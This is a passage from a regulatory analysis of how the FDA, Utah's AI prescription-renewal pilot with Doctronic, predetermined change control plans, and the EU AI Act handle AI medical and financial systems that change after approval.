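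The last criterion is meant to ensure that the professional does not "rely primarily" on the software, a phrase quoted in Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026). The drug-interaction program may therefore lose its exemption once the agent calls it, since no doctor reads the warning. American bank guidance, by contrast, covers the model that advises and excludes the agent that acts.

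The FDA revised its interpretation of the criteria on 6 January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a doctor one recommendation instead of several options was generally a device. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. The change helps makers of tools for doctors but not makers of autonomous agents. CITI Program, a training organisation, says software that advises patients directly also remains "generally device territory".

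### General-purpose agents and intended use

The FDA infers intended use mainly from a manufacturer's claims in labels and advertising. It can also consider the product's design, and JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that functionality alone can bring software under FDA oversight. Inferring intended use this way works well for a program that does one thing, but less well for a language model that can write a letter, fix a spreadsheet and advise a patient on blood-pressure tablets.

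A vendor that sells a language model for general use and makes no medical claims is probably not selling a device. A clinic gives the model a medical purpose when it instructs the model to renew prescriptions and connects it to a pharmacy. The medical intention is then the clinic's, although the clinic may never have thought of itself as a device maker. One sentence of instructions could also add a medical purpose to an agent that previously only booked appointments.

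If the FDA treated everything an agent can do as its intended use, every capable assistant would be a medical device. If it looked only at claims, a maker could avoid regulation by not mentioning what its customers use the agent for. The agent's tools might be a better guide to intended use than either, because a tool that sends prescriptions to pharmacies has only one use, while an assistant that can discuss medicines has many others.

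The FDA has considered generative AI but has published little policy specific to it, so makers of agents have to work mostly from rules written for other software. In October 2023 the agency reported that it had not authorised any device that used generative AI or a large language model. Its digital health advisers met in November 2024 to discuss generative AI in devices, and a year later to discuss its use in mental health. Commissioner Martin Makary presented the January 2026 guidance revisions as a way to promote AI innovation, but *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI. It adds that the FDA issued the guidance without public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

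### The test for a changed device

Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through a premarket notification (510(k)), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), requires a new 510(k) when a device is "about to be significantly changed or modified". Significant changes include any that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" and any major change in its intended use. The maker can't sell the changed device until the FDA clears it.

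The word "could" makes this standard strict. According to the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), if a manufacturer concludes from its risk assessment that a change could have a significant effect, it must submit a 510(k) even if the new version passes every test. The same rule applies when the effect is an improvement.

The FDA also says makers should compare each new version with the one it most recently cleared, and file once the cumulative effect of small changes is significant. British banks have to choose their own baseline for comparison. The device maker still decides whether an effect is significant. If it decides not to file, it records its reasons, which FDA investigators can ask to see.

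The FDA's non-binding guidance gives makers a flowchart. The first question is whether the change is made solely to strengthen cybersecurity and affects nothing else. If so, the maker probably only needs to document it. The same is true of a change that only restores the device to its cleared specification. The FDA's example is a fix to software that cut a specimen's barcode short at an invalid character, although the specification said how to handle such characters.

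Makers of agents could rarely use this second route. A barcode reader's specification defines the correct output, but no specification lists the correct decision for every patient who asks for a renewal. The FDA advises makers whose requirements are missing or ambiguous to continue to the next question.

A maker probably needs a new 510(k) if a change creates or alters a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control effectively. Adding a new measurement to a brain monitor meets this test because an error in it could lead to a misdiagnosis, but removing a measurement that doctors don't use does not meet it. A maker probably also has to file if it must add or alter a safeguard to prevent serious harm. In one example, a maker lets a surgical robot's instrument move slightly further before a fault stops it. The maker has to file even though it found the new distance safe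 in its own analysis.

The final question is whether the change could significantly affect clinical performance. The FDA adds that completely rewriting a core algorithm may require a new 510(k) even if the maker's performance claims stay the same.

### The renewal agent's five changes

Suppose the FDA has cleared the renewal agent and the maker then retrains its drug-interaction program. The maker has to determine whether the new version could miss dangerous combinations that the old one caught. A small change might need only a record in the maker's files, while a substantial one probably needs a new 510(k).

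Replacing the language model is much like rewriting the core algorithm, so a vendor's update will often require a new 510(k). The FDA aims to decide on most 510(k)s within 90 days, excluding the time makers take to answer its questions, but Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice before it retires a model. A maker that started its application when the notice arrived could lose the old model before it had permission to use the new one. Unannounced updates are worse, because makers can't file for them in advance. The FDA also wants makers to know which versions of off-the-shelf software their devices contain, which is difficult if a device uses an alias that always points to the newest model.

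Editing the agent's instructions is also a design change, because the FDA applies that term to every software modification, even one the maker calls a "tweak". Suppose the instructions require a kidney test within the past year before the agent renews a certain medicine, and someone extends the limit to two years. The edit weakens a safeguard, much like the change to the surgical robot, and probably needs a new 510(k). Correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's greeting doesn't need one.

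Giving the agent a new permission could be a major change in intended use, which the FDA covers in a companion guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017). Letting the agent change doses as well as renew prescriptions would almost certainly qualify, but adding one more allergy tablet to the list of medicines it can renew might not.

The notes an agent builds up in use are again the most awkward change. The FDA's guidance defines software as electronic instructions that control a device's actions or output. If the agent writes itself a note that patients on a certain medicine rarely need the kidney test, and then follows it, the note works like an instruction, though one could argue that it is data. Comparing the device with the last cleared version would show the combined effect of such notes, but the FDA expects makers to do this each time they make a change, and nobody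 at the company makes a change when the agent writes a note.

A maker can file less often by putting safeguards outside the agent. The FDA tells makers to judge risk by the severity of harm alone when they can't estimate its probability. A wrongly renewed blood thinner can kill, so many changes to the agent's decisions will look serious. But if the pharmacy connection already blocks any renewal without a recent kidney test, the cleared device controls that risk regardless of what the agent's notes contain.

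### The 2019 discussion paper

In an April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to AI/ML-Based Software as a Medical Device*, the FDA acknowledged that its traditional approach to regulating devices was not designed for adaptive AI. It contrasted adaptive algorithms, which continue to learn, with locked ones, which it defined as giving the same result each time for the same input. The AI devices it had authorised by then were typically locked.

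A device that learned from every patient might need a new 510(k) after each significant improvement. The maker would then have to stop the learning or keep filing new submissions. The FDA proposed that makers describe changes in advance, an idea that later became the predetermined change control plan.

The renewal agent doesn't fit the 2019 distinction neatly. Even without notes, its language model's answers vary from run to run, so the agent isn't strictly locked, even though nothing about it has changed.

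The FDA also divided adaptation into two stages. The algorithm first learns from new data, and the maker then deploys the updated version. This leaves time to check the update before release. An agent's note normally takes effect as soon as the agent writes it, but a maker could hold new notes back until someone has tested the agent with them.

### What Utah allows Doctronic to do

Doctronic runs an online AI health assistant and a telehealth service with human doctors. Utah law allows a state office to suspend enforcement of certain rules while a company tests an AI product. In October 2025, Doctronic and the state signed an agreement for such a test, which they announced on 6 January 2026. The agreement, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lasts 12 months from signing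 and can be extended once by up to 12 more.

The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the medicine. It may not start new medicines, alter a treatment or renew controlled substances. The permitted list has about 190 medicines. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, considers most of them low-risk, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. But the agreement's list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

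A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It then asks about her condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and any tests she should have had. If the renewal fits clinical guidelines, the system sends it to her pharmacy. If it doesn't, or if the patient or pharmacist asks, the system passes the case to a doctor.

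Physicians review less as the pilot proceeds:

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Suppose the system makes a dangerous mistake in one renewal out of 500, and each patient has one renewal. There is a 61% chance that no such mistake occurs among the first 250 patients. There is an 86% chance that at least one occurs in phase two, but the patient may have taken the medicine before a physician sees the mistake. In phase three, if the system handles 2,000 renewals a month, it will make about four of these mistakes a month, and a 5% sample has only a 19% chance of including any of them. Doctronic also uses a language model to review every conversation, which would help if that model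 doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

The schedule is based on the number of patients, regardless of which version of the system they use. If Doctronic replaced its language model after the 1,250th patient, physicians would see only a small sample of the new model's decisions. Yet in its proposal, which is part of the agreement, the company anticipates regular updates to the clinical guidelines and the use of clinical outcomes in AI training. New kinds of service need a written amendment, but changes in how the AI reaches its decisions don't clearly need one. Under the FDA's test, some of those changes would probably require a new 510(k).

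### Early results and the medical board's objections

TechTarget reports that in the first published data, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Clinicians who reviewed the recommended renewals agreed with most of them.

An AI's agreement with physicians in most cases is hard to judge without knowing how often physicians agree with each other. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, the two rates are about the same. Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews some psychiatric medicines, requires physicians to agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's agreement lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. If physicians agree with each other less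 than 98% of the time, a competent physician could fail Legion's test too, so it would probably be better to weight disagreements by how much harm they could cause.

Doctronic did rate its disagreements this way, and none was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the office by then. Outside testers had found that the system was vulnerable to users who deliberately tried to trick it, and the office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. These results come from phase one, when a clinician had to authorise every request, so they don't show what happens without that check.

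The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in a letter dated 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it wanted the state to suspend the pilot. The next day, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) defended the state's safeguards, and the state kept the pilot going. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, backed the board in May.

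One practical dispute, which officials considered in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), was whether to require that the AI have access to the health record from the patient's regular doctor. Without it, the system depends heavily on the patient's memory. She may know that she had a blood test in spring but not that the result was abnormal. The improvements to the pilot listed in the state's slides include better record requirements and the removal of one medicine from the permitted list.

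In July, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, but Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). Other pilots have followed. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic in October, and reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals. Doctronic also hopes to add injectable medicines once it has shown the system is safe (Fierce Healthcare, *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). Mello warns about this kind of "scope creep", in which approval of one limited use soon leads to a much larger role for AI.

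### A doctor or a device?

The FDA regulates medical products, while the states license the people who practise medicine. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, according to ABC News, and they wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

Utah agreed not to enforce its ban on unlicensed practice against the AI's prescription renewals, and relaxed some telehealth rules. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* calls this a significant departure from traditional state controls. The agreement also protects clinicians who relied on the AI for renewals issued under their names, so a prescription can carry a doctor's name even though no doctor looked at the case.

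Utah can't waive federal law, and the agreement leaves Doctronic responsible for any federal permission it needs. The argument that the AI is practising medicine seems weak, because Congress left medical practice to the states when licensed people were doing it, and Doctronic's AI has no licence. If intended use depends on the maker's claims, Doctronic's proposal also supports treating the product as a device. It calls renewals "repetitive administrative tasks", but it makes medical claims when it describes questioning that mirrors a physician's "clinical decision-making process" and includes a check for drug interactions.

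The exemption for decision support might cover part of the system in phase one, when a physician reviews each recommendation and can check the reasons for it. It would be hard to apply in phase two, because the renewal reaches the pharmacy before a physician reviews it. The product could become a device without any change to its software, because the physician's review moved to a later step. The FDA could also conclude that it was a device all along, since Doctronic always intended it to work alone.

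The question may have little practical effect for now. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. That spares Doctronic an application, but it also means nobody uses the FDA's test when the system changes.

Utah is considering longer-term arrangements, including a form of physician licensing in which the FDA would evaluate an AI's training and the state would monitor a "digital residency". Licensing works for doctors partly because a doctor remains the same person after passing her exams. Doctronic could replace its AI's language model overnight and keep the AI's name, so the state would have to decide which version holds the licence and which changes require a new evaluation.

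## Predetermined change control plans for medical devices

In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the maker of a medical device lists the changes it expects to make and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the maker can later make those changes without a new application. A European insurer's model change policy also gets approval in advance, but it sorts future changes into major and minor ones, while a PCCP has to name the specific changes.

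### What the law allows

The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in its 2019 discussion paper. Congress gave them a legal basis on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a maker needs no new 510(k) for a change that is consistent with its authorised plan. The same applies to high-risk devices, which go through premarket approval, a more demanding process. The section covers all devices, with or without AI.

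The FDA can clear a plan for a 510(k) device only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't get a weak device cleared by promising to improve it later. The changed device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate, the older device that the maker compared it with. The FDA may require the maker to meet performance requirements for each change, update the label, and notify people if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

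Section 515C also limits which versions of a device can serve as predicates. Suppose a company gets version 1 of a device cleared with a plan and uses the plan to reach version 3. A competitor that wants to show its product is equivalent must compare it with version 1, because the FDA never reviewed version 3. Without this rule, each new device could build on changes that no regulator had reviewed.

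The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) is non-binding guidance on what the agency wants in a plan for devices that use AI. The FDA reissued it in August 2025 with the same three parts (FDA, 2025). The revision removed references to Biden-era AI policy, according to The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary on Mondaq, indicates that the 2025 version also kept the 2024 approach to automatic updates and intended use.

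### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. A change may improve a measure of performance by retraining the model on new data, let the device accept input from more machines, or adapt it to a subgroup of the patients it already serves.

The second part is the modification protocol, which explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It covers four subjects:

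- **Data:** where new data will come from, and how the maker will keep test data away from the people and software that train the model. Test data should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a set amount of new data or a measured drift.
- **Performance tests:** the measures, the statistical methods and the pass marks. If a change fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records it and doesn't release the change.
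- **Updates:** how the maker will install the new version, tell users about it and monitor it afterwards.

The rules on test data matter because a maker may test many versions. If a useless update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten such updates passes is about 40%, assuming the results are independent. Reusing test data is also a problem because developers gradually learn which changes do well on it, so the FDA asks makers how they will prevent this.

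The FDA also wants makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the version just before it. The comparison with the original can reveal small losses in performance that add up over several updates.

The third part is the impact assessment. The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect each other, and their combined effect. Suppose a maker plans to retrain a program that reads X-rays and also to let it accept images from a new machine. Each change might be safe alone, but the retraining data may not include any images from the new machine.

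### A patient monitor inside and outside its plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, false alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity (the share of real episodes the software detects) must stay within a set margin of its original value.

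The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original version detects 90% of episodes and the margin is 3 points. The retrained version must detect at least 87%. It detects 895 of 1,000 test episodes, or 89.5%. The standard error is √(0.895 × 0.105 / 1,000), or about 1 point, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 87.6% to 91.4%. The whole interval is above 87%, so the retrained version passes if false alarms have also fallen enough. If it passes, the maker updates the label, tells users, records the change and releases the new version without asking the FDA.

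The amount of test data can determine whether the maker can release a version under the plan. If the maker had only 200 test episodes and the software detected 179 of them, the rate would still be 89.5%, but the interval would start at about 85%, which is too low for release.

In the FDA's second scenario, the maker retrains the model in the same way. False alarms and sensitivity don't change, but the model can now also predict that a patient will become unstable, a function the maker hadn't planned. The maker wants to add this claim to the label, but needs a new submission because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

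The FDA's other examples draw similar boundaries.

| Device | Inside the plan | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Running on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Using a heat-sensing camera; a version for patients instead of doctors |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
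| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity; more types of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung on the same X-rays |

If the ventilator maker makes a change that is on its list but can't follow the agreed method, the FDA says the maker needs a new submission. A plan authorises a change only if it is tested as the plan specifies, so a maker can't substitute an easier test.

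The FDA says that deviating from the plan would generally make a device "adulterated and misbranded", legal terms for products that a company may not sell. The agency can go to court to seize such a product or stop its sale. The guidance is non-binding, but section 515C exempts only changes that are consistent with the plan. Any other change is subject to the ordinary test for a changed device.

### Automatic updates, local updates and intended use

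A plan must state whether software will install each change automatically or a person will be involved. The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes, including those in devices that adapt continuously to new data, but says they add complexity. It suggests that makers limit how much these updates can change the device, and recommends discussing them with the agency before applying. It doesn't say what limits it would accept.

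The rest of the guidance suits occasional releases better than frequent ones. The label should describe the current version's performance, and a new version may need a new device identifier. If a model changed every night, the maker would need to automate the tests, the records and the notices to users as well as the learning.

A plan must also state whether each change will be the same everywhere or differ between hospitals or patients. If it will differ, the maker must explain which local conditions justify the difference. In the ventilator example, the maker retrains the model to improve its recommendations at particular sites and installs the new version only there. Local versions can help where patients differ, but they are harder to test. A small hospital might supply only 200 episodes a year, too few to pass the test in the patient-monitor calculation. With 50 hospitals, the maker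 could also have 50 versions to monitor.

All planned changes must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA generally also wants them to stay within the device's indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients it is for. The FDA thinks most changes to indications are too hard to assess in advance, though it might allow some, such as adding a compatible device. The skin-lesion software could do the same analysis for patients as it does for doctors, but the FDA regards this as a different product with new risks, since patients may act on a result that a doctor would question.

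### How many devices have a plan

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that they found 794 devices, of which 43 (5.4%) had a plan. The FDA authorised the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023.

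A second study, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, examined the specialty with by far the most AI devices. Using FDA data through April 2026, it found that 34 of 870 different radiology AI devices, or about 4%, had plans. This share is lower partly because the FDA cleared many of those devices before plans were available. Use is growing, since the FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices that year, so perhaps 9% of the new ones had a plan. This estimate is rough because the two counts used different methods.

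The researchers also counted 170 devices with plans across all specialties. That figure evidently includes devices without AI, since 3 of the 37 radiology devices with plans had no AI.

The radiology plans mostly cover retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment, and improvements to the algorithm. These changes are modest, as expected given that the FDA asks for a few specific, testable ones.

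Few medical devices, if any, seem to learn continuously in use. When the FDA issued its guidance in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were locked, and there is no clear public sign that this has changed. Manufacturers have so far used change control plans to replace one locked version with another, although the FDA developed the idea partly for devices that adapt by themselves.

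A plan only helps with changes that would otherwise need a new submission, and some makers may not intend to make any, so the low numbers don't necessarily mean that plans are failing. Dabek and colleagues, however, call the low use a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices and suspect there are barriers that nobody has identified yet.

### What the public can see

The FDA recommends that public summaries of a device describe the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance requirements and how users will hear about updates. Makers can leave out trade secrets.

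Many summaries fall short of this. In the study by Dabek and colleagues, 90% of the plans had a public list of modifications, 83% a protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. Only 72% had all four. Among the plans that covered notification, 30% included contacting users directly and 70% relied on changes to labels or instructions, so a radiologist who doesn't reread them could easily miss an update.

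The radiology researchers scored public documents on an eight-point scale based on the FDA's guidance. Scores ranged from 0 to 8 and averaged 5. For 9 of the 34 devices, the FDA's database and the device's own summary disagreed, and the researchers resolved the conflict by hand. None of the summaries described continuous monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining.

The plans themselves may well contain these details. The FDA asks makers about both subjects in its guidance on the protocol, but neither is on its list of what a public summary should include. The researchers want the FDA to require standardised reporting of both as a condition of authorising a plan.

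### An update to Fibresolve

Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it, with a predetermined change control plan, through the De Novo process, which is for new kinds of device with no predicate. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the manufacturer used the plan to update the software.

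The plan uses older names for its parts. One part lists the kinds of change the company may make, and an "algorithm change protocol" describes how to develop and test them. The protocol covers the same four subjects as the FDA's guidance. Fibresolve is locked, so the company trains and tests a new version before replacing the old one.

The updated version had to meet the same statistical targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. (Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly identifies as not having it.) The company divided its data so that no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. Otherwise, the model could have done well partly by recognising patients it had already seen. The company also checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one in any of the patient subgroups it tested.

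The fixed overall targets prevent a gradual decline across all patients. The subgroup test as described is weaker because it compares each version only with the previous one. Small losses for patients over 75, for example, could add up while the overall figure stayed on target. Comparing each version with the original in every subgroup would prevent this, but the company would need enough patients in each subgroup.

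### The radiology petition

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of radiology software, asked the FDA to exempt several types of such software from 510(k) review. The exemption would have let a company that already had a clearance release new products of these types without that review if it monitored them after launch, trained users and met transparency requirements. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026 and suggested that makers use change control plans to achieve some of the same aims.

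The FDA argued that clearance for one device doesn't prove a company can develop the next one well. According to Carey, the agency reviewed every device it had cleared under one product code over several years. It had put every application on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or results, although many of the makers already had a similar device on the market. The petition would also have let makers decide which safeguards were proportionate, and the FDA would have had no way to evaluate each maker's plan. This is close to the principles-based approach of British financial regulators.

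Harrison.ai also argued that radiologists would notice if a device got worse. The FDA disagreed, using mammograms as an example. When software flags a possible cancer, the doctor often needs a biopsy to tell whether the software is right. A hospital could therefore use a faulty update for a long time before anyone noticed, which is a good reason to test updates before release.

The RSNA, a radiologists' society, objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small modifications. A change control plan can't cover new products because it applies only to changes to one device, and adding a new disease usually takes the device outside its indications.

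In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai complains that plans "do not address the core problem", which it says is the amount of evidence the FDA wants for software that detects many conditions at once. It would like the agency to rely more on tests of the software alone and less on costly studies in which several doctors read the same set of cases. The company would profit from lower requirements, but it is right that a plan doesn't reduce the evidence needed for a new function. Whether the FDA asks for too much evidence is a separate question from how it should handle changes.

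### Arguments for and against advance approval

The main benefit for makers is certainty. If a company retrained its model every three months and each version needed a 510(k), the 90-day review target would mean it almost always had an application pending. With a plan, it would do most of the regulatory work once. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, argues that without good plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay getting improvements to patients.

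Patients also benefit because the maker has to commit to its pass marks before it sees the results. A company that has spent a year on an update will be tempted to excuse a slightly disappointing result. A British bank can revise its own threshold for a material change, but a device maker generally needs a new submission to change its plan.

A clear boundary makes violations easier to prove, but the FDA still depends on inspections to find them. It doesn't review each change made under a plan, and it doesn't intend to reassess those changes when the maker submits a later application. The maker keeps the test results in its own records. The FDA Group, citing ProPublica, reported in September 2025 that the agency had lost more than 400 workers who support inspections, and more than 20% of the staff of its device centre. The loss of device staff could also slow the review of plans.

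Publishing more about each plan would let hospitals and researchers do some of the checking. The usual objection is that the FDA's reviewers see the full plan and that companies need to protect trade secrets. That objection is reasonable for training methods but much less so for pass marks. A competitor learns little from knowing that an update must detect at least 87% of cases, while a hospital could compare that figure with its own results.

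Plans also take a lot of work, which could be especially hard for small companies. An appendix to the FDA's guidance contains 83 numbered questions about the protocol, though not all apply to every device. A large company can spread this work over many products and may already have test data from many hospitals. Eglovitch reports that Dabek and colleagues found the process generally accessible to makers with different levels of experience. But they studied authorised plans, which provide little evidence about companies that gave up or never tried.

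The FDA limits the risk of proposing a change control plan. Makers can ask for feedback on a draft, and if the agency finds problems that the maker can't fix, it may still authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan. Plans are also optional, and a maker that has one can still submit any change in the ordinary way, so a maker that never uses its plan loses mainly the work of writing it.

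The most difficult objection is that nobody can list every change beforehand. The patient monitor unexpectedly learned to predict, and a maker that builds on another company's model can't describe a version that doesn't exist yet. Customers may also change the model themselves. The FDA Group reports that Mosaic Clinical Technologies has petitioned the FDA about models that interpret images and text, which hospitals are expected to fine-tune on their own data. Mosaic wants to know whether such a model is itself a device that needs clearance, and whether it is a finished device or only a component. If a hospital retrains the model, it is unclear who should write the plan and who should run the tests.

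Defenders can reply that a plan only has to describe the kind of change and how it will be tested. When the ventilator maker wrote its plan, it didn't know what data each hospital would supply or what weights the retrained model would have, but it knew what good recommendations looked like and could check the model's recommendations against patients' outcomes. Any change outside the plan still goes through ordinary review.

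This reply works well for a model with one narrow task, because a few measures capture most of what matters. It is less convincing for a general-purpose model, where a new version may pass every planned test yet still behave differently in a situation nobody thought to test. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement. A maker could plan to replace a language model within stated limits, but would have to persuade the FDA that its tests cover what the replacement might do.

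## The EU AI Act: one definition across credit, insurance and medical devices

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, covers credit, insurance and medical devices with one definition of an AI system and one test of whether a change makes it a new system. Like the American law on change control plans, it exempts some changes that the maker planned in advance. But no regulator has to approve the plan for a credit system.

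### A definition that includes decisions

Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Because of the word "may", the definition covers both locked and adaptive systems.

The hardship agent easily meets this definition because its deferral is a decision and its reply is content, and the definition doesn't require either to be a quantitative estimate. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that AI agents satisfy every element of the definition, and they read "adaptiveness" as covering the memory an agent accumulates. The Act doesn't define "agent", so its scope doesn't depend on what counts as agentic. The script that defers one payment when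 the default risk is below 10% is probably not an AI system, because it applies a fixed rule and infers nothing.

Counting a firm's systems is harder. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an agent that delegates work to three specialist agents. This could be one system or four, depending on whether the specialists are also sold separately, and the number determines how many assessments the firm must carry out.

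### Which uses are high-risk

Meeting the definition brings few duties by itself. The demanding duties apply to high-risk systems and fall mostly on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The table follows the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk | Duties start |
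|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Evaluating a person's creditworthiness or producing a credit score | Detecting fraud; monitoring existing loans for the bank's own prudential purposes | 2 December 2027 |
| Insurance | Assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance | Car and home insurance; handling claims | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices | Devices, and their safety components, that need an outside assessment | Devices that don't need one | 2 August 2028 |

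The claims agent is therefore not high-risk, and neither is the card-fraud model. The default-risk model is high-risk if the bank uses it to decide on ordinary consumer loans.

The hardship agent is a borderline case. According to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, the draft defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay, which is much of what the agent judges. The bank could reply that the customer already has her loan, and that the draft excludes monitoring credit exposures after granting credit. But that exception covers systems intended solely for monitoring, while the agent decides whether to grant relief. A deferral also resembles the extension of a credit line, which is on the Commission's list of essential services.

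The bank can't avoid the question of whether its system is high-risk by splitting the system up. If several AI systems jointly have a material influence on a decision about a person, the European Commission would treat them as one system, and it extends this to agents that work through linked actions. Adding a loan officer wouldn't help either, because human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. The type of loan does matter, because the draft excludes leisure and travel loans. An agent that handled only holiday loans might not be high-risk, but it probably would be if it also handled mortgages.

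The dates in the table reflect the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the AI Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that it took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties would have started. The duties for credit assessment were delayed by sixteen months, according to the National Law Review.

Systems already on the market also get a grace period, and the Omnibus clarified its scope, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act applies to them only once their designs change significantly. A bank that launches its agent before the cut-off could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, which gives it an incentive to describe every later change as minor.

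### What makes a modification substantial

Before selling a high-risk system or putting it into use, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. These cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, among other things.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or modifies its intended purpose. The modified system is legally a new system and needs a new assessment. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) quotes the Act's examples of changes that may affect compliance: a new operating system or software architecture.

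The examples come from Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble. The recital is stricter than the article because it covers a change that "may affect" compliance, while the article covers one where compliance "is affected" as a result. Under the recital, a bank might have to reassess its agent after any major change, even if the new version passed every test. Under the article, the bank could argue that the test results show compliance was unaffected. The article is the binding text, so the bank would have the better argument, but a cautious bank might not want to rely on it.

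The Act sets no numerical threshold, unlike the EU's rules on capital models. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a fine-tuning update that cut a language model's rate of recommending urgent care from 29.0% to 10.8%. This is a large change in safety-relevant behaviour, but the paper leaves open whether it would require a new assessment.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the think tank CERRE, cites the Commission's general guide to product rules, under which a company doing a new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification didn't affect.

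### Changes the provider planned

Article 43(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after launch. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. According to CERRE, the changes must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

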